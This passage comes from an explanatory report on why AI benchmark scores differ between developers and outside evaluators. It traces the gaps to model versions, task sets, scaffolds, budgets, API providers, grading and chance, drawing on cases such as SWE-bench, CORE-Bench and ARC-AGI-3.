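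Scale's own results for GPT-5 show how much such limits can matter. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reported 23.3% for GPT-5 when the benchmark came out in September 2025, the best score at the time. An early version of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists 36.3% for the model at high reasoning effort, with 250 turns and no cost cap. The Scale Labs leaderboard now lists 41.8%, which is 18.5 points above the first score. The text above the current leaderboard still gives top models' scores as around 23%, although the leader, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, has 61.5%.

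Outside evaluators also disagree about which model is better. Scale puts GPT-5.4 about 7 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and CAIS puts it about 6 points behind. Both used a plain command-line scaffold. For GPT-5.4 alone, their scores differ by 8.6 points, over three times the standard error of the difference even when treating the two runs as independent samples. One possible cause is that CAIS limits time while Scale limits turns. A model that reasons for a long time before each command would lose more under a time limit. When CAIS switched GPT-5.4 to OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, the score rose to 54.7%, which closes a little over half of the gap to OpenAI's figure.

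Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in CAIS's runs than in Anthropic's. Results like this should be very rare if developers' scores exceed outside scores only because developers inflate them.

Developers sometimes include outside scores in their tables, which can make scores within a table hard to compare. Google DeepMind lists the older Gemini 3 Pro at 43.3%, the same figure as on Scale's leaderboard, and probably took it from there. If so, the 10.9-point improvement to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 54.2% in Google DeepMind's table partly reflects a change of evaluator. On Scale's leaderboard the improvement is only 2.8 points, although Scale also changed scaffolds between those two runs. Two scores in a developer's table are usually comparable if the developer measured both.

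### Terminal-Bench

Google DeepMind reports Terminal-Bench 2.0 results more openly. Its table has one row for results in Terminus-2 and another for the best result a developer has reported with any other scaffold. GPT-5.3-Codex scores 64.7% in the first row and 77.3%, using Codex, in the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 68.5% in Terminus-2 is higher than the first score but well below the second. OpenAI's release table for GPT-5.4 lists only the 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both scores can be accurate, but a reader who sees only one can be misled about which model leads.

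The benchmark's version matters even more than the scaffold, and a Terminal-Bench score is almost useless without the version number. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports 90.6% for its new model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 89.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same table lists 31.2% for DeepSeek's model and 51.8% for Claude Opus 5.

In September 2026, Anthropic and Artificial Analysis had similar scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on version 4.0, at 57.9% and 60% respectively. Anthropic is OpenAI's competitor, not the model's developer, so the comparison doesn't test a developer's claim about its own model. Chance alone could also explain the 2.1-point gap unless the benchmark is very large. With 100 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of 4.9 points.

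### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The American government's evaluator, CAISI, publishes the most detailed outside tests of models from Chinese developers. Many of these models have open weights, so CAISI can run them on its own servers. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

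DeepSeek and CAISI both reported scores on two of the same benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 90.1%, and CAISI found 90%. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek lists 80.6%, and CAISI found 74%. The agreement on GPQA Diamond is not fully independent, because CAISI used it to check that it had set up the model correctly and would presumably have looked for a fault if the scores had differed.

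Most of the disagreement about the model's overall level comes from benchmarks that DeepSeek did not report. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, an agent must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and they scored 32% and 46% respectively on a set of hacking challenges (CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset). A developer can therefore report every score accurately and still make its model look better than it is, by choosing benchmarks on which the model does well. CAISI says it committed to its own list before it saw any results, which protects against choosing benchmarks to suit a conclusion. The list still isn't neutral, because a different set of private benchmarks could have put the model somewhat higher or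 lower.

CAISI condenses its results into one figure with a method from school testing, item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from all the results together, then scales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro received 800 points and Claude Opus 4.6 received 999, so Claude's odds of solving any given task are roughly three times as high. The formula assumes that one number describes a model's ability across hacking, programming, science, puzzles and mathematics. V4 Pro's results do not fit that assumption well, since it beat Claude Opus 4.6 on one mathematics test, 97% to 92%, but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench.

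Z.ai, another Chinese developer, claimed in June 2026 that its GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, with ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also calls it probably the strongest open-weight model for coding at its release. The comparison with Claude did not hold on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, with standard errors of 4.5 and 4.0 points. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, a few lines of formatting instructions, so it used the prompt. An evaluator who did not know about the prompt would have reported a gap on those tests too.

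DeepSeek reported a score of 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified for an older model, R1-0528, while CAISI measured 44.6% and Epoch AI 33%. The two outside scores are almost as far apart as CAISI's and DeepSeek's, so at least 11 points of the almost 25-point gap between DeepSeek's score and Epoch AI's are due to Epoch AI's setup or CAISI's, not to DeepSeek. CAISI tested this model and two others for a report in September 2025. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the report said that developers' own software-engineering scores tend to be optimistic, and attributed the differences to agent setups, token budgets, tools, randomness and variations in the dataset. NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, omits this and covers only how DeepSeek's models compare with American ones.

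CAISI's two reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi models don't help to check the developer's scores, because they don't show any of them beside the results. The first, from late 2025, gives Kimi K2 Thinking 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, just above DeepSeek V3.1 at 54.8% and below GPT-5 at 63.0%. Since CAISI tested all three, the ranking is more informative than the individual scores. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, but only on hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser. Two weeks earlier, CAISI alone had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9. The joint assessment doesn't explain the change, so even a government's score is best quoted with its date.

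### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap is on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, its chief research officer said o3 had solved over 25% of the problems with aggressive use of computing power, while every other available model was below 2%. After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found a score of around 10%, according to a news article carried by BusinessGhana.

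OpenAI's December results included a lower bound that matched Epoch AI's later result, but the announcement and the headlines used the higher figure. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold, more computing power per problem, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's run covered 180 problems from the November 2024 version of the benchmark, and Epoch AI's covered 290 from the February 2025 version.

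If the newer set still contained the 180 older problems, the change of problems cannot explain the whole difference between the scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. A system that solved those 45 and none of the 110 additional problems would still score 15.5% on the larger set, well above 10%.

The remaining explanation is a difference between the systems tested. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company had optimised the public model for speed and everyday use, and said that this might change benchmark results. The December score may therefore well have been accurate for a system that customers could not buy. This explains the gap but hardly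 excuses the announcement, since most people who heard "o3 scores 25%" would have expected that score from the o3 they later paid for.

### How to trace a gap

When two scores for one model differ, readers can look for the cause in this order: model version, task set, scaffold, reasoning effort and budget, number of attempts and selection among them, grader, and chance. Model version and task set come first because if either differs, the scores don't measure the same thing. Chance comes last because it is the only cause an error bar covers. DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified is a good test case. DeepSeek reports 80.6%, and CAISI's more exact figure is 73.6%, a gap of 7.0 points.

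CAISI and DeepSeek appear to have tested the same model version. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's published weights and ran them on its own machines, and its GPQA score matched DeepSeek's. With o3, a difference in model version could have been enough to explain the gap between scores.

CAISI uses 489 of the 500 tasks. If DeepSeek ran all 500, it solved 403. Even if those included all 11 tasks that CAISI leaves out, DeepSeek's score on the other 489 would be 392/489, or 80.2%. The task set therefore accounts for at most 0.4 points. The choice of tasks can matter far more on other benchmarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model called Beam scores of 66.1% on the first version of SWE-Bench Pro and 76.5% on the "hard" part of the second version. A reader who overlooks the change of tasks could mistake the difference for a ten-point improvement.

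CAISI's scaffold is the basic agent that comes with the Inspect harness. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% in this setup, only 1.8 points below the 80.8% that Google DeepMind lists for it, compared with a 7-point drop for DeepSeek's model. The scaffold may suit Claude better, but the difference between the two drops is about one and a half standard errors, so it could also be luck.

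Reasoning effort does not explain the gap between DeepSeek's and CAISI's SWE-bench Verified scores for V4 Pro. CAISI's score of 73.6% matches the one *DeepSeek-V4* reports for the model's lowest-reasoning mode, but this is a coincidence. CAISI says it used the maximum setting, and its GPQA Diamond score of 90% supports this, since *DeepSeek-V4* reports only 72.9% on that benchmark for the lowest-reasoning mode.

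The budget is harder to dismiss. CAISI stops an agent on this benchmark after 500,000 weighted tokens, which it calculates as

W = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input counts the whole conversation again on every turn. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation per turn, half of them its own writing, would reach CAISI's limit after about 190 turns, close to the 200 or so that Epoch AI's limits would allow. An agent that adds 5,000 tokens per turn, 4,500 of them its own reasoning and commands, would have only about 58 turns under CAISI's limit, against about 89 under Epoch AI's. A model at maximum effort is more like the second agent, particularly since CAISI keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, as DeepSeek recommends. V4 Pro may therefore have failed some tasks because it ran out of budget.

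DeepSeek labels its GPQA score "Pass@1", meaning one attempt per question, but labels its SWE-bench Verified score only "Resolved", which doesn't specify the number of attempts. One attempt is normal practice on SWE-bench Verified too, and Google DeepMind states this for its own models. A developer can also select results by trying several prompts or scaffolds and publishing the best one, and outsiders cannot tell this from the finished table.

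The grader probably doesn't contribute to this gap. CAISI's July report describes its score as the percentage of relevant test cases the model's code passed, while its May report on V4 Pro uses the percentage of tasks solved. If CAISI did give credit for passing some of a task's tests, its score would be higher than under the usual all-or-nothing rule, and the true gap would be even wider. Scoring rules do matter on ARC-AGI-2, where CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63% and the ARC Prize Foundation's verified score is 68.8%. CAISI notes that it averages over tasks, while the foundation calculates its official score differently.

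Finally, chance. CAISI gives a standard error of 2.8 points for V4 Pro, so the gap is 2.5 standard errors. If DeepSeek's score has its own standard error of 1.8 and the two are independent, the combined figure is

√(2.8² + 1.8²) = 3.3

and the gap is 2.1 standard errors, which would come up by luck about 3 or 4 times in 100. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could easily supply two or three of the seven points. The budget and the scaffold are the likeliest sources of the rest. To find out how much each contributes, CAISI would have to run V4 Pro again with a larger budget and the same scaffold, and then with another scaffold and the same budget.

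## Experiments that change one setting at a time

A few evaluators have run experiments that change one setting while keeping the model and tasks the same. The resulting differences in score range from too small to measure to more than 80 points.

### Prompts, scaffolds and API providers

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. Prompt wording therefore seems to matter little when a modern reasoning model answers multiple-choice questions, although an effect of two or three points could go undetected with so few questions.

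On agent benchmarks, the scaffold makes a much bigger difference. Switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Because these are the largest of several gaps, chance probably accounts for part of them. It is unlikely to account for all of them, since the ten identical runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared never differed by more than 6 points. Epoch AI concludes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, but two models are too few to establish this.

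The API can also affect the score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its Responses API, compared with the Chat Completions format that nearly all providers support. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says its model scored 23 points higher through MiniMax's own API than through Chat Completions on tau-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer. Epoch AI cites this figure but did not test it, and MiniMax has an interest in steering customers to its own API.

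In its study of API providers, Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B, gpt-oss-120B and two versions of Kimi K2 on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. Every model's score depended on the provider, though some models' scores varied much more than others. Epoch AI also ran GLM-4.6 on tau-bench's retail tasks. GLM-4.6 played both the agent and the customer through the same provider, so a faulty provider could affect both sides of the conversation.

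Epoch AI also found that some providers refused requests because of rate limits, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many providers, and it paid for the experiments on its platform. A few answers ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens. gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for this benchmark, so Epoch AI dropped the providers that allowed fewer.

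In one case, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who saw only those results could have concluded that effort makes no difference to this model.

Epoch AI counted unresolved errors as failures in this test. If errors hit a fraction f of the questions regardless of difficulty, a model that would otherwise score p gets

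observed score = p × (1 − f)

A model that would score 80% gets 72% if one question in ten ends in an error. Three retries should remove most random errors. If each request independently failed 30% of the time, fewer than 1% of questions would fail four times in a row. The remaining failures probably came from providers that kept refusing requests for a while.

Epoch AI resolves errors before publishing a score on its public hub, so this test overstates how much the choice of provider affects the hub's scores. This rule may be less effective against cut-off answers, which can arrive without an error message and look like ordinary wrong answers.

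### The design of HAL

Princeton's HAL varied models, scaffolds and benchmarks on a much larger scale. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The team deliberately mixed expensive and cheap models. A million output tokens cost $75 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

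| Benchmark | What the agent does | Scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Operates live websites | Browser-Use, SeeAct |
| AssistantBench | Completes web tasks with several steps | Browser-Use |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web search and reasoning | Open Deep Research |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of published papers | CORE-Agent, HAL's generalist |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses and plots scientific data | SAB Self-Debug |
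| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | SciCode Tool Calling |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs software | SWE-agent, HAL's generalist |
| USACO | Solves competitive programming problems | USACO Episodic + Semantic |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | HAL's generalist |

The team wrote the generalist scaffold itself and gave it the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. The other scaffolds come from earlier work. The team originally ran a second scaffold on TAU-bench, but threw out the results after finding in the transcripts that its prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

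HAL's harness is separate from the scaffolds and can run any scaffold that takes a task as input and returns an answer in a standard form. It records the tokens and cost of each attempt. It also spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours.

The team found that keeping a model fixed can be difficult. Some providers replaced the weights behind a model's API name without notice, and aggregators such as OpenRouter could serve different quantizations of a model (versions with weights stored at lower precision to save memory) under one name. An evaluator who means to change only the scaffold may therefore change the model as well.

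HAL's experiment did not cover every combination, and only three of the nine benchmarks had two usable scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, the team ran Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Opus 4.1 because it expected the Opus evaluation to cost about $20,000, half as much as all the others together.

### What HAL found about scaffolds and reasoning effort

Scaffolds built for one benchmark usually beat the generalist scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found that SWE-agent scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, and CORE-Agent in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard. If the two types of scaffold were equally good and the comparisons independent, the specialised one would win at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time and at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

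The advantage may not hold on other benchmarks. On Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website, which includes newer models than the paper, the three best agents on GAIA all use the generalist. The top agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores 74.5%.

The paper's main example of how scaffolds affect cost comes from Online Mind2Web. GPT-5 in SeeAct scored 42.3% for $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored 40.0% for $1,577. But the two runs differ in both model and scaffold, so the scaffold may account for only part of the ninefold difference in cost. A more useful finding from the same benchmark is that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so an evaluator who used only one scaffold would have favoured one company's models.

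The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini at a higher and a lower reasoning effort. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The paper's abstract overstates this result when it describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs". The 21 cases include ties, so accuracy may have fallen in fewer than half of the combinations.

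Even without ties, 21 of 36 would be weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm, because if every difference were a coin toss, at least 21 would go against the higher setting about one time in five. It is safer to conclude that more effort brought no consistent gain on these benchmarks. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the finding may not apply to the "xhigh" and "max" settings of newer models.

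### HAL's cost-accuracy frontier

To show whether a better score is worth its price, HAL also plots every agent's accuracy against its cost on each benchmark and draws a line, called the Pareto frontier, through the best combinations of the two. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent, and no mixture of agents, scores higher for the same cost. HAL allows mixtures because a user can send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another.

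HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard is an example. The benchmark gives an agent the code from a published paper, and the agent has to install the supporting software, run the code and answer questions about the results. Three of the leaderboard's 49 entries are on the frontier by this rule. The table lists those three and two entries that are not on it.

| Model and scaffold | Accuracy (%) | Cost of the run | On the frontier |
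|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort), HAL's generalist | 8.9 | $2.05 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.1, CORE-Agent | 20.0 | $12.55 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 62.2 | $68.33 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 77.8 | $87.16 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent | 51.1 | $412.42 | No |

Claude Opus 4.1 is easy to rule out, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher for about a fifth of the money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is less obvious, since no single agent beats it at its price or below. But suppose a user sends a share w of the tasks to Opus 4.5 and the rest to DeepSeek V3.1. The mixture costs as much as Sonnet 4.5 when

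12.55 × (1 − w) + 87.16 × w = 68.33

which gives w = 0.748. The expected accuracy is then

0.252 × 20.0 + 0.748 × 77.8 = 63.2%

This is one point above Sonnet 4.5. On a benchmark of 45 tasks, one point is less than half a task, so Sonnet 4.5's exclusion from the frontier could easily be due to chance. The frontier is better at showing big differences. On SciCode, for example, o3 and o4-mini both scored 9.2% in different scaffolds, but o3 cost $111.11 and o4-mini cost $1.74.

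The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the paper's nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven, more than any other model, but this doesn't make it a good choice for difficult work, since its better run on CORE-Bench Hard scored 11.1%.

The frontier also depends on prices, which can change after a model's release, as when the price of o3 fell by 80%. When the team counted tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of its eight benchmarks. The dollar costs on the CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard also leave out the discounts providers give for cached text, so they probably overstate what a long agent run would cost a user who uses caching.

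### CORE-Bench Hard with a different scaffold

Claude Opus 4.5 is on that frontier because of a change of scaffold. In November 2025 the HAL team ran the model on CORE-Bench in CORE-Agent and reported 42%. Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code and got 78%. Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) describes how the team checked this result, corrected grading errors and arrived at 95%.

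The rise from 42% to 95% has two separate causes, one of which is the change of scaffold. Under the same automatic grading, Opus 4.5 solved 19 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Agent and 35 in Claude Code, a gain of 16 tasks, or 35.6 percentage points.

The remaining 17.7 points come from the grading. The automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of tiny differences in decimals, and others because the agent had read an ambiguous question in a reasonable but unexpected way. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight such tasks. It also removed one task whose data had disappeared from the web. The final score is 42 out of 44, or 95.5%. (Eight new passes would make 43, so one of the eight had probably passed already, unless the removed task had.)

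Only the Claude Code run has a manually graded score on the leaderboard, so 42% and 95.5% are not comparable. Some of CORE-Agent's failures may have been grading errors too. CORE-Agent would have solved 19 of the 44 remaining tasks (43%) if none were, and 27 (61%) if all eight were. With corrected grading, the effect of the scaffold is therefore still large, between 34 and 52 points. Higher spending doesn't explain it, because the Claude Code run cost $87, while HAL's two earlier runs of Opus 4.5 that scored 42.2% cost $169 and $153.

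Three other Claude models reacted differently to the change. All the scores in this table use the automatic grading.

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4 | 62.2 | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 46.7 | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 | −8.9 |

In CORE-Agent the older Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 by four tasks. In Claude Code it loses by 16. The size of this reversal is

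(35 − 19) − (19 − 23) = 20 tasks

or 44 points, about three times its standard error even if the four runs count as independent samples. The drop for Opus 4.1 alone is only four tasks and could be luck. So it is unclear whether Claude Code made Opus 4.1 worse, but it clearly helped Opus 4.5 much more.

The two Sonnet rows are less certain because the effort setting may have changed along with the scaffold. Their CORE-Agent scores match leaderboard entries labelled high effort, but the Claude Code entries have no effort label.

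Kapoor offers two possible explanations for the pattern. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. An evaluator could test the first explanation by running Opus 4.5 in another company's coding agent, and the second by removing the detailed instructions from CORE-Agent and running it again. Either way, the pattern is hard to fit with Epoch AI's view that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, because the model with the highest score gained the most.

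### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much can depend on what a scaffold lets a model remember. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal of each game by playing it. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained that the score for each level depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a human baseline:

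level score = min(1, (human actions / agent actions)²)

An agent that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1% for that level. An agent that finishes every level with a quarter more actions than the human baseline gets 64%. An agent can therefore solve every game and still score about 60%.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to ARC Prize's scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and left it only its past moves and some brief notes. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the model with settings that keep the reasoning and summarise old messages instead of deleting them (which it calls compaction). On the public games, the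 score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The developer ran that test itself on public tasks and changed two settings together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is misleading because Opus 5's score comes from the Semi-Private games, which ARC Prize does not publish.

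ARC Prize ran its own comparison in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It used two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives the scores and costs on the Semi-Private games, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

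| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gain (points) | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

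The runs behind the two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in effort level as well as scaffold. At the same effort level, the Provider Adapter adds 35.9 points at "max" and as much as 80.5 points at "low". It also costs less at every setting. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it was about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

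Reasoning effort affects scores much more with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, scores rise from 35.2% with no reasoning ("none") to 62.7% at "max", although "low" does much worse than "none". With the Provider Adapter, all six scores are within 3.2 points of one another. Effort probably matters more when an agent loses its earlier reasoning, because it has to work out the game again before every move. The Provider Adapter scores are also so close to 100% that extra effort can't raise them much.

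According to ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so small differences between rows mean little. The policy also caps the cost of a run on the Semi-Private games at $10,000. All twelve Astra runs cost more, and ARC Prize's report does not explain the exception.

### A common scaffold or a tuned one

These experiments make it harder to choose between using the same scaffold for every model and using the one that suits each model best, which is often the developer's own product.

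Evaluators use a common scaffold mainly to take the choice of software away from anyone with an interest in the result. ARC Prize also uses one because a clever scaffold may contain the solution. The Decoder reports that the foundation wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who wrote software for the task.

Some results on ARC-AGI-3 support this concern. With a hand-crafted scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize put as much human knowledge as it could into a "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The foundation also adapted OpenClaw, an agent with memory and the ability to run code, which scored 5.2%. The two entries may have used different models, but a score of 95.3% on public games is weak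 evidence of how the same system would do on new ones.

The weakness of a common scaffold is that equal software does not guarantee equal treatment. HAL's team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected, so that one scaffold could rank all models fairly. CORE-Bench Hard shows how this can fail. Write the score of model m in scaffold s as

score(m, s) = average + model effect(m) + scaffold effect(s) + fit(m, s)

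where the last term is how well that particular model and scaffold suit each other. In a common scaffold, the average and the scaffold effect are the same for every model and cancel out of any comparison. The fit does not cancel. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1, it was large enough to reverse their order. A common scaffold can also go out of date, as CORE-Agent perhaps did, and then it penalises the newest models, which are the ones readers most want to know about.

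Testing a model in a tuned or commercial scaffold gives a better estimate of what it can do when set up well. A company wants that estimate before it buys a coding agent. An evaluator judging whether a model could carry out a cyberattack needs it too, because a low score from a poor scaffold would be falsely reassuring. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis took this approach with GDPx, a test of long professional tasks. It ran models in their developers' own agents where possible, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish news site Tamindir. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% in Claude Code, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% in Google's Antigravity and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6% in Codex.

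Those scores are hard to interpret as a comparison of models, because Opus 5.5 may be the best of the three models or Claude Code may be the best of the three products. Updates also change commercial products, so an evaluator who cannot keep the old version may be unable to repeat a result. Kapoor adds that developers can train their models to work well in their own scaffolds, which gives them an advantage over outsiders who build a scaffold.

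François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has suggested how to tell acceptable tuning from cheating. The Decoder reports that he rejects scaffolds that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general API settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. Retained reasoning and compaction meet these conditions. Astra also scored 99.9% on unpublished games, so the settings are unlikely to help only on familiar ones. Chollet concedes that using different settings for different providers creates a "potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

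His rule is a good one for API settings but harder to apply to products such as Claude Code. These products are available to every customer, but their developers may have used popular coding benchmarks to improve them. An outsider usually can't tell whether a feature was added to help users or to raise benchmark scores. The best available check is to run the product on private or newly written tasks, where benchmark-specific tuning should help much less.

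Evaluators can also report both kinds of score. ARC Prize now plans to do this for ARC-AGI-3, clearly labelling each result, because it believes the two harnesses measure different things.

Reporting both scores is expensive, and readers mix them up. ARC Prize's two Astra runs at "max" effort cost $43,430 together, more than the whole HAL experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and news coverage compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. Astra's score on the Standard harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's.

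Publishing a labelled score from each scaffold is still better than publishing only one, because the gap shows how much a model's score depends on the scaffold. An evaluator with a small budget could run every model in a common scaffold and rerun only the leading few in their developers' own scaffolds. CAIS did something similar when it ran three GPT-5.4 models in Codex. If the leaders gain about the same amount, their order in the common scaffold is probably reliable. If one gains 36 points and another loses 9, as on CORE-Bench Hard, the evaluator should publish the scores without ranking those models.

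## What transcripts show that scores do not

To learn how an agent got its score, evaluators have to read transcripts, which are long. HAL's 21,730 attempts contain over 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or about 115,000 tokens per attempt. Evaluators therefore leave most of the reading to language models and check a sample of the results themselves.

### How evaluators read thousands of transcripts

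Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, to analyse 2,184 HAL transcripts. The transcripts came from 48 combinations of model and scaffold on AssistantBench, CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline. The team looked for six kinds of behaviour: breaking an instruction, misusing a tool, recovering from a mistake, checking an answer, running into an obstacle such as a crashed browser, and taking a shortcut.

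For each kind, the team began with a simple question and rewrote it in stages until it became a rubric, a set of rules for answering yes or no. On AssistantBench, for example, an agent counts as having checked its answer only if it confirmed the key results with a second, independent source. GPT-5 then applied the rubrics to the transcripts.

People still have to find out how often the flags are wrong, which takes two measures:

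precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all real cases

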